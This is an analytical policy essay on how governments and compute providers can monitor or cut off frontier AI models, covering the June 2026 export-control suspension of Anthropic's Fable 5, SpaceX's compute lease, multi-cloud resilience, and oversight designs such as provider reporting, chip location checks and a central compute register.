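Provider A has strong leverage over Larch during training, because few other companies could supply the roughly 38,000 H100s that a 10^26 FLOP run needs. Once the run ends, Larch can copy the one-terabyte model to Provider B in 80 seconds. Provider A can then refuse to train the next version, but it can't stop Provider B from running this one.

Running the model also takes far less hardware than training it. Sixteen H100s have enough memory for one copy, and training takes about 2,400 times as many chips. Serving millions of people still takes a great many chips, so the providers that run inference have some leverage over a popular product, but very little over someone who wants one copy for a few users. An official who wants to use Provider A's leverage therefore has to act before the training ends.

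### The order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) calls this the first such case.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Two days later Amazon, an Anthropic investor, compute provider and reseller, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

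The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the flaw enabled a cyberweapon to work.

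Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes, without describing the threat. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he refused.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The company needed a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered transfers to foreigners living in the United States and to some of Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according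 to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Providers' KYC checks on companies wouldn't have solved this, because an American bank may employ Canadians. Anthropic also asked AWS to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). AWS posted a notice at 9:26 p.m. Washington time, about four hours after the letter, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable. Customers could still switch to Anthropic's older models, which stayed available.

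The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 it let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 it removed the remaining controls on both models. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security problems, tell officials about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests.

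### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. If there is an unacceptable risk that particular exports will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, the department's export regulations also let it notify a company that those exports need a licence. This notice, an "is-informed" letter, takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

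The main objection is that someone who uses a model over the internet doesn't receive the model, because the user only sends prompts and gets answers while the weights stay on the provider's machines. The Commerce Department's own earlier advice is consistent with this objection. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act also suggests that many members thought the department lacked authority over remote access.

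The government could reply that a user can extract much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this probably doesn't make access an export. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempts that version. If the possibility of recovering source code doesn't make a program's release an export, the possibility of copying a model through its answers probably doesn't make access to the model one either.

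In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the government's authority more plausible. He thinks the weights fit the export rules best, though a control on them alone would affect Anthropic's foreign employees but not ordinary users. Some answers might also count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and didn't single out any kind of answer.

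The letter's scope and the way the department issued it also drew objections. The regulation concerns military intelligence in certain countries, but the letter covered every foreigner in the world. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 Act. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, later testified that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

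No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The November 2026 rule on remote access covers chip exports, so it doesn't settle the question either. The Commerce Department could therefore send another developer a similar letter, and the developer would have to decide within hours whether to obey an order that a court might later reject.

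### One letter, several clouds

Lutnick addressed his letter to Anthropic, which then had the models switched off on other companies' cloud platforms. AWS said it was acting at Anthropic's request. The evidence for Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry is indirect and comes from Anthropic's promise on June 30 to "re-enable access" on all three. An official who can compel the developer may not need to know every cloud provider it uses before acting.

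The developer still needs help from some of its hosts to cut off a model. AWS offered Fable through Amazon Bedrock and a version of Anthropic's own platform (AWS, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists two versions of a later model on Google Cloud, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google. Anthropic can presumably switch off the version it manages, but it would need Google to remove the other. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised customers to check whether managed services or secondary platforms were still sending requests to the suspended models, though it didn't identify any that were.

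Anthropic had resisted the informal request, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the formal order while announcing that the company would comply. As an American company preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic also had a great deal to lose by defying the order. The case is good evidence about a developer that obeys legal orders it dislikes, but much weaker evidence about one that is willing to break the law or is based somewhere US penalties can't easily reach.

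If Larch defied a similar order, it could keep the model running at sites where it controls the machines, even after other providers removed it. It could also send copies abroad. In the 90 minutes that Anthropic reportedly had, Larch could copy its model to 67 places one after another over a single 100-gigabit link. The official would then have to find and contact every provider, including any that rented machines to a front company like Bramble.

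R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and that a model offered over the internet has no stock to count or storage site to visit. This is a good argument against sorting millions of users by nationality, but a weaker one against cutting off the model itself, because the model has to run on chips in a building someone controls. To cut it off, the government would need to know the model was in that building and have authority over whoever controls it.

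### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

In May 2026 Anthropic took all the capacity of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, which has over 300 megawatts of power. SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the competing Grok models and had moved its training to the newer Colossus 2. Anthropic later booked capacity at Colossus 2 too. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that the compute would go mainly to inference for Claude subscribers.

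Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote on X that the company reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI took actions that "harm humanity". Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm. The press release didn't include the condition, and Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, found it unclear whether the contract did.

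SpaceX's share prospectus gave different terms. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice, according to the passage Willison (2026) quotes. A week later, Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease with a mutual 90-day right to cancel. He also said SpaceX might need the compute back if supply became very tight, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

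The two descriptions are compatible if 180 days was the shortest time the deal could last. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) interprets SpaceX's June filing to mean that neither side could give notice until about August, so the earliest exit was in early November. By October the companies had changed the terms. Anthropic's prospectus describes two agreements, under which notice can first be given in January and March 2027.

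| | Company filings | Musk's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Through May 2029 | 180 days |
| Ending it | 90 days' notice from either side; by October, no notice before January or March 2027 | 90 days' notice from either side |
| Reasons for taking compute back | The notice clause requires none | Very tight supply, or harm to humanity |

The notice clause gives SpaceX commercial leverage but is too slow to be much use in an emergency. If SpaceX gave notice on the first possible day in January, Anthropic could keep using that compute until early April. A separate clause might allow immediate suspension for illegal or dangerous use, but neither company has described one. SpaceX could physically disconnect the machines at any time, though it might then owe Anthropic a lot of money.

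SpaceX might also struggle to tell whether Claude had done harm. As the compute provider, it normally wouldn't see the prompts, so it would probably learn of an incident from Anthropic, the victims or the press. Because SpaceX competes with Anthropic, outsiders would find it hard to judge whether it had suddenly withdrawn compute for safety reasons.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

Microsoft has cut off some services to a customer over how it used them. The customer wasn't an AI developer, but the case shows what can happen when one provider acts alone. In August 2025 The Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit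 of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and hadn't looked at the customer's content.

The unit had apparently already moved its data. According to The Guardian, it transferred as much as 8,000 terabytes out of a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands within days of the August report. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military confirmed this, so it isn't certain that the work continued there. A developer would need much less warning to move a model. Over a 100-gigabit link, the unit's data would take about a week to transfer, while Larch's model would take 80 seconds.

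Microsoft's withdrawal still had some effect, since the unit had to replace the services it lost. But a customer's next provider may be less free to refuse service. In October 2025 The Guardian reported that a joint cloud contract between Israel's government, Google and Amazon barred the two companies from restricting the government's use of their services, even if that use broke their usual terms. An official who relies on providers to cut off customers would need to know whether their contracts allow it.

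### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A government can also pressure a developer through its customers. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in early March. The designation required the military to stop using Anthropic's models and barred defence contractors from using them in government contracts (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

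In a much broader announcement on X, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had written that no company that did business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the Pentagon, so this would have cut Anthropic off from its three largest cloud suppliers at once.

The formal designation was narrower. Cloud companies had to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work, but they could still rent chips to Anthropic and sell Claude to other customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft said they would keep offering it outside defence work, and Amazon signed its large compute contract with Anthropic that April. Anthropic was still fighting the designation in court in June. Hegseth's broader version shows how splitting work among providers can fail to protect a developer, because all three clouds depended on the same government customer.

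### Five providers with unequal shares

Suppose Larch rents 100,000 chips, with 35% from Provider A, 30% from Provider B, 15% from Provider C and 10% each from Providers D and E. Its public service needs 50,000 chips at busy times, and it uses the rest for training and research. This is roughly the split that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI. For simplicity, the example assumes that Larch can move any job to any chip and gives its public service priority over training and research.

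| Who withdraws | Chips left | Users' demand met | Chips left for training and research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100,000 | 100% | 50,000 |
| E | 90,000 | 100% | 40,000 |
| D and E | 80,000 | 100% | 30,000 |
| A | 65,000 | 100% | 15,000 |
| A and B | 35,000 | 70% | 0 |
| Everyone except E | 10,000 | 20% | 0 |
| Everyone | 0 | 0% | 0 |

If Provider A withdrew because it thought the current model was dangerous, Larch could keep serving every user by giving up research. The withdrawal would instead delay the next model, because a training run at 10^26 FLOP would take at least 228 days with 15,000 chips, rather than 90 days with 38,000. If Providers A and B both withdrew, users would notice slower answers or tighter limits, but the current model would still be running.

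Even Provider E alone has enough chips to run 625 copies of the model. If the official is worried that the model helps people build weapons, a cutoff that leaves 625 copies running solves very little. If the aim is to make Larch negotiate, losing Provider A might be enough. If all five providers withdrew, Larch would still have the file and could look for a sixth.

A complete cut-off is harder when several providers have to act. If each of five providers independently had a 95% chance of acting on the day it received an order, the chance that all five would do so would be about 77%. The official would have to plan for a provider acting late, even if none meant to resist.

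Real developers can't move their work so freely. Larch would have to adapt its software to different chips, and its customers might be tied to one cloud or region. Before Anthropic and SpaceX expanded their deal, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3–5 billion. Yet Colossus 1, SpaceX's first site, has 300 megawatts, only about 6% of the 5 gigawatts that Anthropic planned to have in 2026. By share of capacity, the site would matter less to Anthropic than Provider E does to Larch, although Anthropic has since rented more from SpaceX.

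### Protection from abuse

Splitting work protects a developer fairly well against one hostile provider. SpaceX could raise its price or take back its chips to help Grok, but Anthropic would keep its other suppliers. A provider can also harm a developer it still supplies, as Anthropic's supporters might say Amazon did with its report. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. But Sacks called the report's then unnamed source highly credible. Providers who know a model well are useful sources of evidence about it, even if some of them compete with its developer.

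Using several clouds gives a developer much less protection against a government. In June, Fable became unavailable on all of its clouds because the order went to the company that controlled the model. Larch could protect itself better by placing weights and chips beyond its government's reach, but that would also put them beyond the reach of a justified order.

The R Street Institute warns that any future administration could use the same power against a company it disliked, without having to prove harm. Some critics suspected this had already happened because of Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon, but Sacks denied it. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". The government hasn't published that evaluation, so outsiders can't check either account.

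Using the power may also weaken it. Nolan reports that after the order, politicians in France and Britain argued that their countries depended too heavily on American AI. One French presidential candidate said that a country this dependent could be "unplugged overnight". If foreign customers move to models and data centres outside American control, a later US order will reach fewer of them.

Removing a dangerous model from its main platforms would still protect many people, and attackers would have to find a copy and the chips to run it. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent legal process. Rozenshtein wants Congress to create such a process, with clear standards.

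Such a law would have to let officials act quickly, since a developer can copy its weights while they are still arguing. One compromise would be an emergency order that names the model, goes to the developer and its known providers at the same time, and expires after seven days unless a court renews it. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to defend the Fable order before a judge by June 19, and again by June 26 if it still wanted to keep the model off.

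## Choosing who should carry the duty of oversight

Lawmakers have to decide who must carry out oversight and who is accountable when it fails. California, New York and the EU put most of their AI duties on developers, while the November export rule requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers. A government could also put duties on every compute provider, rely on controls built into chips, or set up a central register that brings together providers' reports. It could combine these designs, which fail in different circumstances, though a developer that lies would be hard to oversee under any of them.

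### Duties on every provider

Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers should have "legal obligations and ethical responsibilities" because governments otherwise depend on what developers report about themselves. A provider filling any of the four roles they describe could act as "a first line of detection of violations". This works well against a developer that lies about its compute totals, since Provider A can still see from its bill how many chips Larch rented.

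It works less well if Provider A has invested in Larch or competes with it, as Amazon and Google do with Anthropic, because Provider A could then gain or lose money by reporting. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that oversight through providers may affect competition, but expect the effects to be limited because the rules would cover only very large providers and customers. The problem would then affect fewer companies, but they would include the ones with the largest stakes in developers.

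Amazon's warning about Fable in June 2026 shows that an investor may still report a developer. But the report was voluntary, and critics could question Amazon's motives. If the law required compute providers to report the same figures about every large customer each month, an investor couldn't lawfully stay silent and a rival would find it harder to exaggerate.

Small providers would find such duties harder to afford, because a compliance officer costs about the same whether a company has three large customers or 300. Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a US company with a hub in Malaysia, for *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Rudometkin said that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the November rule. He also said he supported it if it helped get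 products to the right people. He spoke less than two weeks after the rule took effect, so his comments are better evidence that it creates extra work than of how much that work will cost.

A government could exempt providers with fewer than, say, 1,000 AI chips. Larch would then need about 38 exempt providers, and a way to make them work together, to hide a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP. The exemption would be riskier for inference, because a stolen model can run on 16 chips.

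Foreign providers leave a bigger gap. In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) warned that allied governments might resent American cloud companies reporting on their citizens to Washington. A group of French experts had already told President Macron that the US plan raised concerns about privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". Allison and Triolo suggested that developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information with one another. Cloud companies would only confirm that a developer had reported.

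That would keep most of the sensitive detail out of American hands, but it depends on other governments joining. The United States can also influence foreign providers by attaching conditions to the chips they buy. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) lets companies export certain chips to China only if, among other conditions, the recipient runs "rigorous" KYC checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. Such a condition works only while the provider wants more American chips, and someone still has to check that the provider complies.

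The design fails in a different way when a developer owns its data centres. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover these data centres too, so that a company can't avoid the rules by calling its computing internal. The official would then have a legal right to Google's records of its own training runs, for example, but would have no second company's records to compare them with.

### Duties on the developer

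Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that a statute "should aim its coverage at large AI developers rather than AI models or uses". Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

They compare this with financial regulation. A regulator can approve a medicine once, because the product doesn't change after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because an employee might sabotage a safety system or a thief might steal a training method. Rules about individual models would cover neither case. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also by Ball, adds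 that the idea of a single finished "model" may soon be outdated if developers adjust the weights continually.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach suits split compute, although they weren't writing about it. Larch's spending would count whether it went to Provider A, Provider B or Larch's own building. Officials could tell whether the law applied without first deciding whether rollouts were training. Ball and Ramakrishnan list other questions that a compute threshold raises, such as whether to count work twice if a run fails and restarts from a checkpoint. Under their approach, Larch would instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its systems, and would report major decisions in between.

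Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger of $1 billion in spending would miss some developers that California covers. A training run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP takes about 82 million H100 chip-hours, or $205 million at an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour. Adding trial runs, at Egan and Heim's upper estimate, would bring the total to $820 million, so a developer could cross the threshold and still spend less than $1 billion. Lawmakers could lower the spending figure or test both spending and compute, as Ball and Ramakrishnan allow. California already does something similar by putting extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

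*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) raises the opposite problem, that thresholds based on company size may catch large firms in other industries that are only exploring AI. Counting only AI research spending avoids most of this, though an official would then have to separate that spending from the rest of the company's budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan also concede that dangerous capabilities might spread to companies too small for their rules to cover, and that they have no "very good answer" to that.

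### When the developer lies

Ball and Ramakrishnan address one kind of dishonesty, in which a developer divides its research spending among several companies so that none reaches $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to deal with this. Veil piercing lets a court hold a company's owners responsible for what the company did, and labour and banking law have tests for treating companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think evasion would be obvious, since only five to ten American companies work at the frontier.

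This answer is convincing for Larch Holdings and its Irish subsidiary, but it doesn't help if Larch reports for the whole group and gives false figures. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention independent auditors and constant inspections like those at nuclear plants, but only as options that a law might include. They don't explain how an inspector would find a training run that the developer had left out of its report. Koonin (2026), a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, argues that the verification problem makes AI development fundamentally different from the development of earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses.

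California's law partly addresses this by forbidding developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, and by protecting employees who report dangers. An employee may well be the most likely to know about a hidden run. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic's first contract with SpaceX costs every 35 minutes.

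Developers' records on voluntary promises are not encouraging either. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, states that the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. Breaking a voluntary promise is different from lying to a regulator, so this is stronger evidence for making the duties compulsory than for expecting developers to file false reports. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* reports that three states have passed laws on developers' safety frameworks.

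One proposal would give the job to a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs under government supervision. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering one for AI. Every frontier developer would have to follow its rules, and could appeal against its decisions to a government agency and then to a federal court. The organisation could hire people who understand training runs, whom regulators struggle to recruit. Critics fear that the industry would capture it. Its inspectors would still need evidence that didn't come from the developer they were inspecting.

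Governments could also give developers a reason to cooperate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), by Belfield, suggests making access to the newest AI chips conditional on joining an oversight scheme. That's a strong incentive when chips are scarce, but it would weaken if they became plentiful, and it would do little to stop developers from joining and then under-reporting.

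The best outside evidence is likely to come from providers. One advantage of compute thresholds, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, is that compute "may be externally verifiable by entities that monitor or operate compute facilities". So lawmakers who put the main duty on Larch still have good reason to require something of Providers A, B and C.

### Controls built into chips

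A control inside a chip would work wherever the chip went, including in a data centre with no outside provider. Ansari surveyed 20 hardware-level measures in April 2026 and rated how close each was to use. They include cloud billing records and site inspections, both of which officials could use today. Most of the measures that sit inside chips or track individual chips are less developed. The table gives Ansari's ratings for six of them; the last column is an inference from how each would work.

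| Measure | Readiness | If a developer spreads its work |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a chip's location by signal delay | Near-term | Works on every chip, but doesn't show who is renting it |
| Registry of chips | Near-term | Covers self-owned chips too, but lists owners, not renters |
| Tamper-resistant counter of operations | Needs research | Counts at every site, but someone must link the chips to one customer |
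| Proof of training from saved snapshots of the weights | Needs research | Could tie several sites to one model, if inspectors sample all of them |
| Licence that disables a chip when it expires | Needs research | Could stop chips at every site |
| Limits on links between chips | Speculative if built into the chip | Weaker as low-communication training improves |

Location checks are the closest to wide use. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the round-trip time. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond can't be more than 100 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow down the chip's location. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

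American lawmakers want to require something like this. According to supporters' campaign page for *The Chip Security Act*, the bill aims to make companies "verify that advanced AI chips remain in authorized locations". The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

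Nvidia has since partly confirmed this. On November 30, it announced that neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify where their chips are. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses server data as well as signal delay. The software so far monitors more than 100,000 chips, far fewer than OpenAI alone was using a year earlier.

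Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date. It also cites the think tank CSET, which says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would usually be enough to tell whether a chip was in Malaysia or Beijing, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it was in.

The Chip Security Act isn't law yet. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and two other bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The act would cover advanced chips shipped abroad, so it wouldn't affect Larch's use of American data centres.

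The Chip Security Act may not require location signals at all. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose periodic audits instead, and gives it up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman says she has no legal training, but her argument that inspections must be random or at very short notice is sound without it, because a smuggler could otherwise move the evidence first.

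Even perfect location checks would leave most of the official's questions unanswered. A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents remotely would pass, because it is where it should be. The official needs the provider's records or one of the less mature measures to find out who is using the chip and how much.

Operation counters would help most with totals. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, but Ansari thinks those counters are a weak defence against a dishonest owner, because engineers designed them for debugging and software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. If chipmakers started now, secure counters would be widespread enough sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

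Proof of training could expose a false report more directly. Each chip would regularly save a fingerprint of the weights it was working on. Inspectors would take the logs from a sample of chips and rerun short stretches of training to check whether the results matched the developer's declaration. Researchers still need to develop protocols that are secure and efficient enough to use. If Larch hid its account with Provider C, inspectors wouldn't know to sample the chips there.

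Disabling chips remotely is the most contentious measure. One scheme that Ansari describes would cut a chip to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expired. A government that controlled the licences could shut down a developer's computing at every site without contacting any provider, so other countries have good reason to refuse chips that allow this. The Chip Security Act's supporters emphasise that its text can't be read as requiring "a kill switch". Ansari notes proposals to require several governments' consent before chips can be disabled, but nobody has worked out the details.

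Chip controls also depend on who makes the chips. Nvidia's software doesn't cover the Google and Amazon chips used for Anthropic's two largest cloud contracts. Google designs its own chips, owns the data centres and builds models, so an official would want independent evidence, such as a site inspection or the electricity supplier's records.

### A central register

Ansari observes that each provider's records cover only its own machines. With a register, each provider would regularly report its large customers, the group each belongs to and the chip-hours billed to each, and the register's staff would add up the figures. The clearest case for a register is Larch's group, which passed the threshold with 86 million chip-hours although no provider could have worked out the total alone. Seferis and Fist's detection method also needs someone to gather the reports.

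Banks have worked with a similar system for decades. In the United States, they must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, usually within 30 days of spotting them. FinCEN puts the reports in one database, which investigators from many agencies can search. A bank doesn't see what other banks have filed, and it is not allowed to tell the customer about a report.

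Banks must also report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, whether or not they look suspicious. A bank adds up a customer's deposits across its own branches, but not those at other banks. Someone who deposits $9,000 at each of three banks triggers no cash report, much as Larch's three accounts triggered no warning. If one of the banks finds its deposit odd and files a suspicion report, an investigator may connect it with the others. Dividing the money is a crime only if the person does it to avoid the reporting rules. Compute law could make the same distinction, so that a developer wouldn't break the law merely by using several suppliers.

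FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicion reports and 20.8 million cash reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The best-known evidence on the reports' value comes from the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, which surveyed 19 institutions about their activity in 2017. The institutions' software and staff produced about 16 million alerts, from which they filed roughly 640,000 suspicion reports. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement.

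If that share applied to all 19, about one alert in 625 led to a follow-up. The rest were not necessarily false alarms, because investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, and a report that nobody needs this year may help with a later case. The Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators say that most of the people they recommend for prosecution appear in at least one bank filing, although many of those filings are routine cash reports. The banks that commissioned the survey also wanted lighter duties. The figures show how many alerts banks sift through for each follow-up, but not whether that work is worthwhile.

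A compute register should have fewer false alarms if it collects routine totals rather than reports of suspicious activity. Banks can be penalised for failing to report a suspicious customer but rarely for reporting too many, so they have a reason to report anything doubtful. A provider that only had to report chip-hours above a fixed number wouldn't have to judge which customers were suspicious. The register would also cover far fewer customers. The official could phone every company that bought enough compute for a 10^26-operation training run, whereas FinCEN could never phone everyone who deposits $10,000.

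The register would still show how much compute a group had bought, but not what the compute was for. Bank reports have the same weakness, which is why investigators follow them up. Resellers such as Copse would also have to file reports.

### Keeping rivals' secrets

Competition law makes it risky for providers to share customer information among themselves. In 1969, the US Supreme Court found that makers of cardboard boxes had broken antitrust law by telling one another the latest prices they charged particular customers, even though they hadn't agreed to fix prices. If Providers A and B swapped details of what Larch bought and paid, they would be doing something similar. A legal duty to report to a government office is much safer, because the companies don't see each other's figures and the reports can leave out prices.

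The office would have to be careful about what it told providers. If it told Provider A that Larch's group had reached 86 million chip-hours, Provider A could subtract the 36 million it had sold and learn that its rivals had sold 50 million. The office should take its questions to Larch instead. It would also need strong security, because the list would interest foreign spies as well as rivals.

A lighter version would leave the records with the providers. When investigators name a suspect in a serious case, FinCEN can ask banks across the country to search their accounts, and only those with a match need to reply, within two weeks. An official could ask the same of compute providers after an incident. This would help an official who knew Bramble's name find its account with Provider C, but it wouldn't reveal that Larch had crossed a threshold unless someone had already thought to ask.

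Nvidia may already be building something like a private register. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that neoclouds must give Nvidia their customers' names and capacity needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) says Nvidia has reportedly also told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, which one critic said would "definitely hurt business".

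Nvidia can get answers from foreign neoclouds that a regulator in Washington can't, because a neocloud that refuses may receive no chips. But Nvidia sells to the neoclouds' competitors and has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. It could use the lists to decide which customers to favour, and a company that thought Nvidia had treated it unfairly would have no public way to appeal. If the government kept the register instead, the law would limit how officials could use the information, and a court could enforce those limits.

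### What each design can do

The designs work best together when their evidence comes from different companies. Larch would carry the main duty, because only Larch can explain what its jobs were for and act on its model wherever Larch controls it. Providers would report chip-hours to a register, so an official could check Larch's figures independently. Location checks would show whether exported chips had moved. If Larch lied about a run on rented chips, the official could still find the unexplained chip-hours, but only under accounts that someone had linked to Larch.

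The table compares each design on its own, except that the register is assumed to come with a requirement that providers report to it. "Chip controls now" means location checks and registries, and "later" means secure counters and licences that don't exist yet.

| Design | Developer cooperates? | Identity | Totals | Incidents | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on providers | Yes | Yes | Each provider's share only | Break-ins at providers, but few model failures | Yes, if every provider acts |
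| Duties on providers | No | Partly; front companies may pass | Share under known accounts | Break-ins at providers | Known accounts only |
| Duties on the developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most, but fewer on managed services | Yes, with help from some hosts |
| Duties on the developer | No | Large, visible companies only | No | Only if staff, victims or others report them | Penalties, but no direct control |
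| Chip controls now | Yes | Owner, but not renter | No | Moved chips only | No |
| Chip controls now | No | Owner, but not renter | No | Moved chips, unless someone defeats the check | No |
| Chip controls later | Yes | No | Yes, if someone adds up the counts | No | Yes |
| Chip controls later | No | No | Partly, if the counters resist tampering | No | Partly, if the licences resist tampering |
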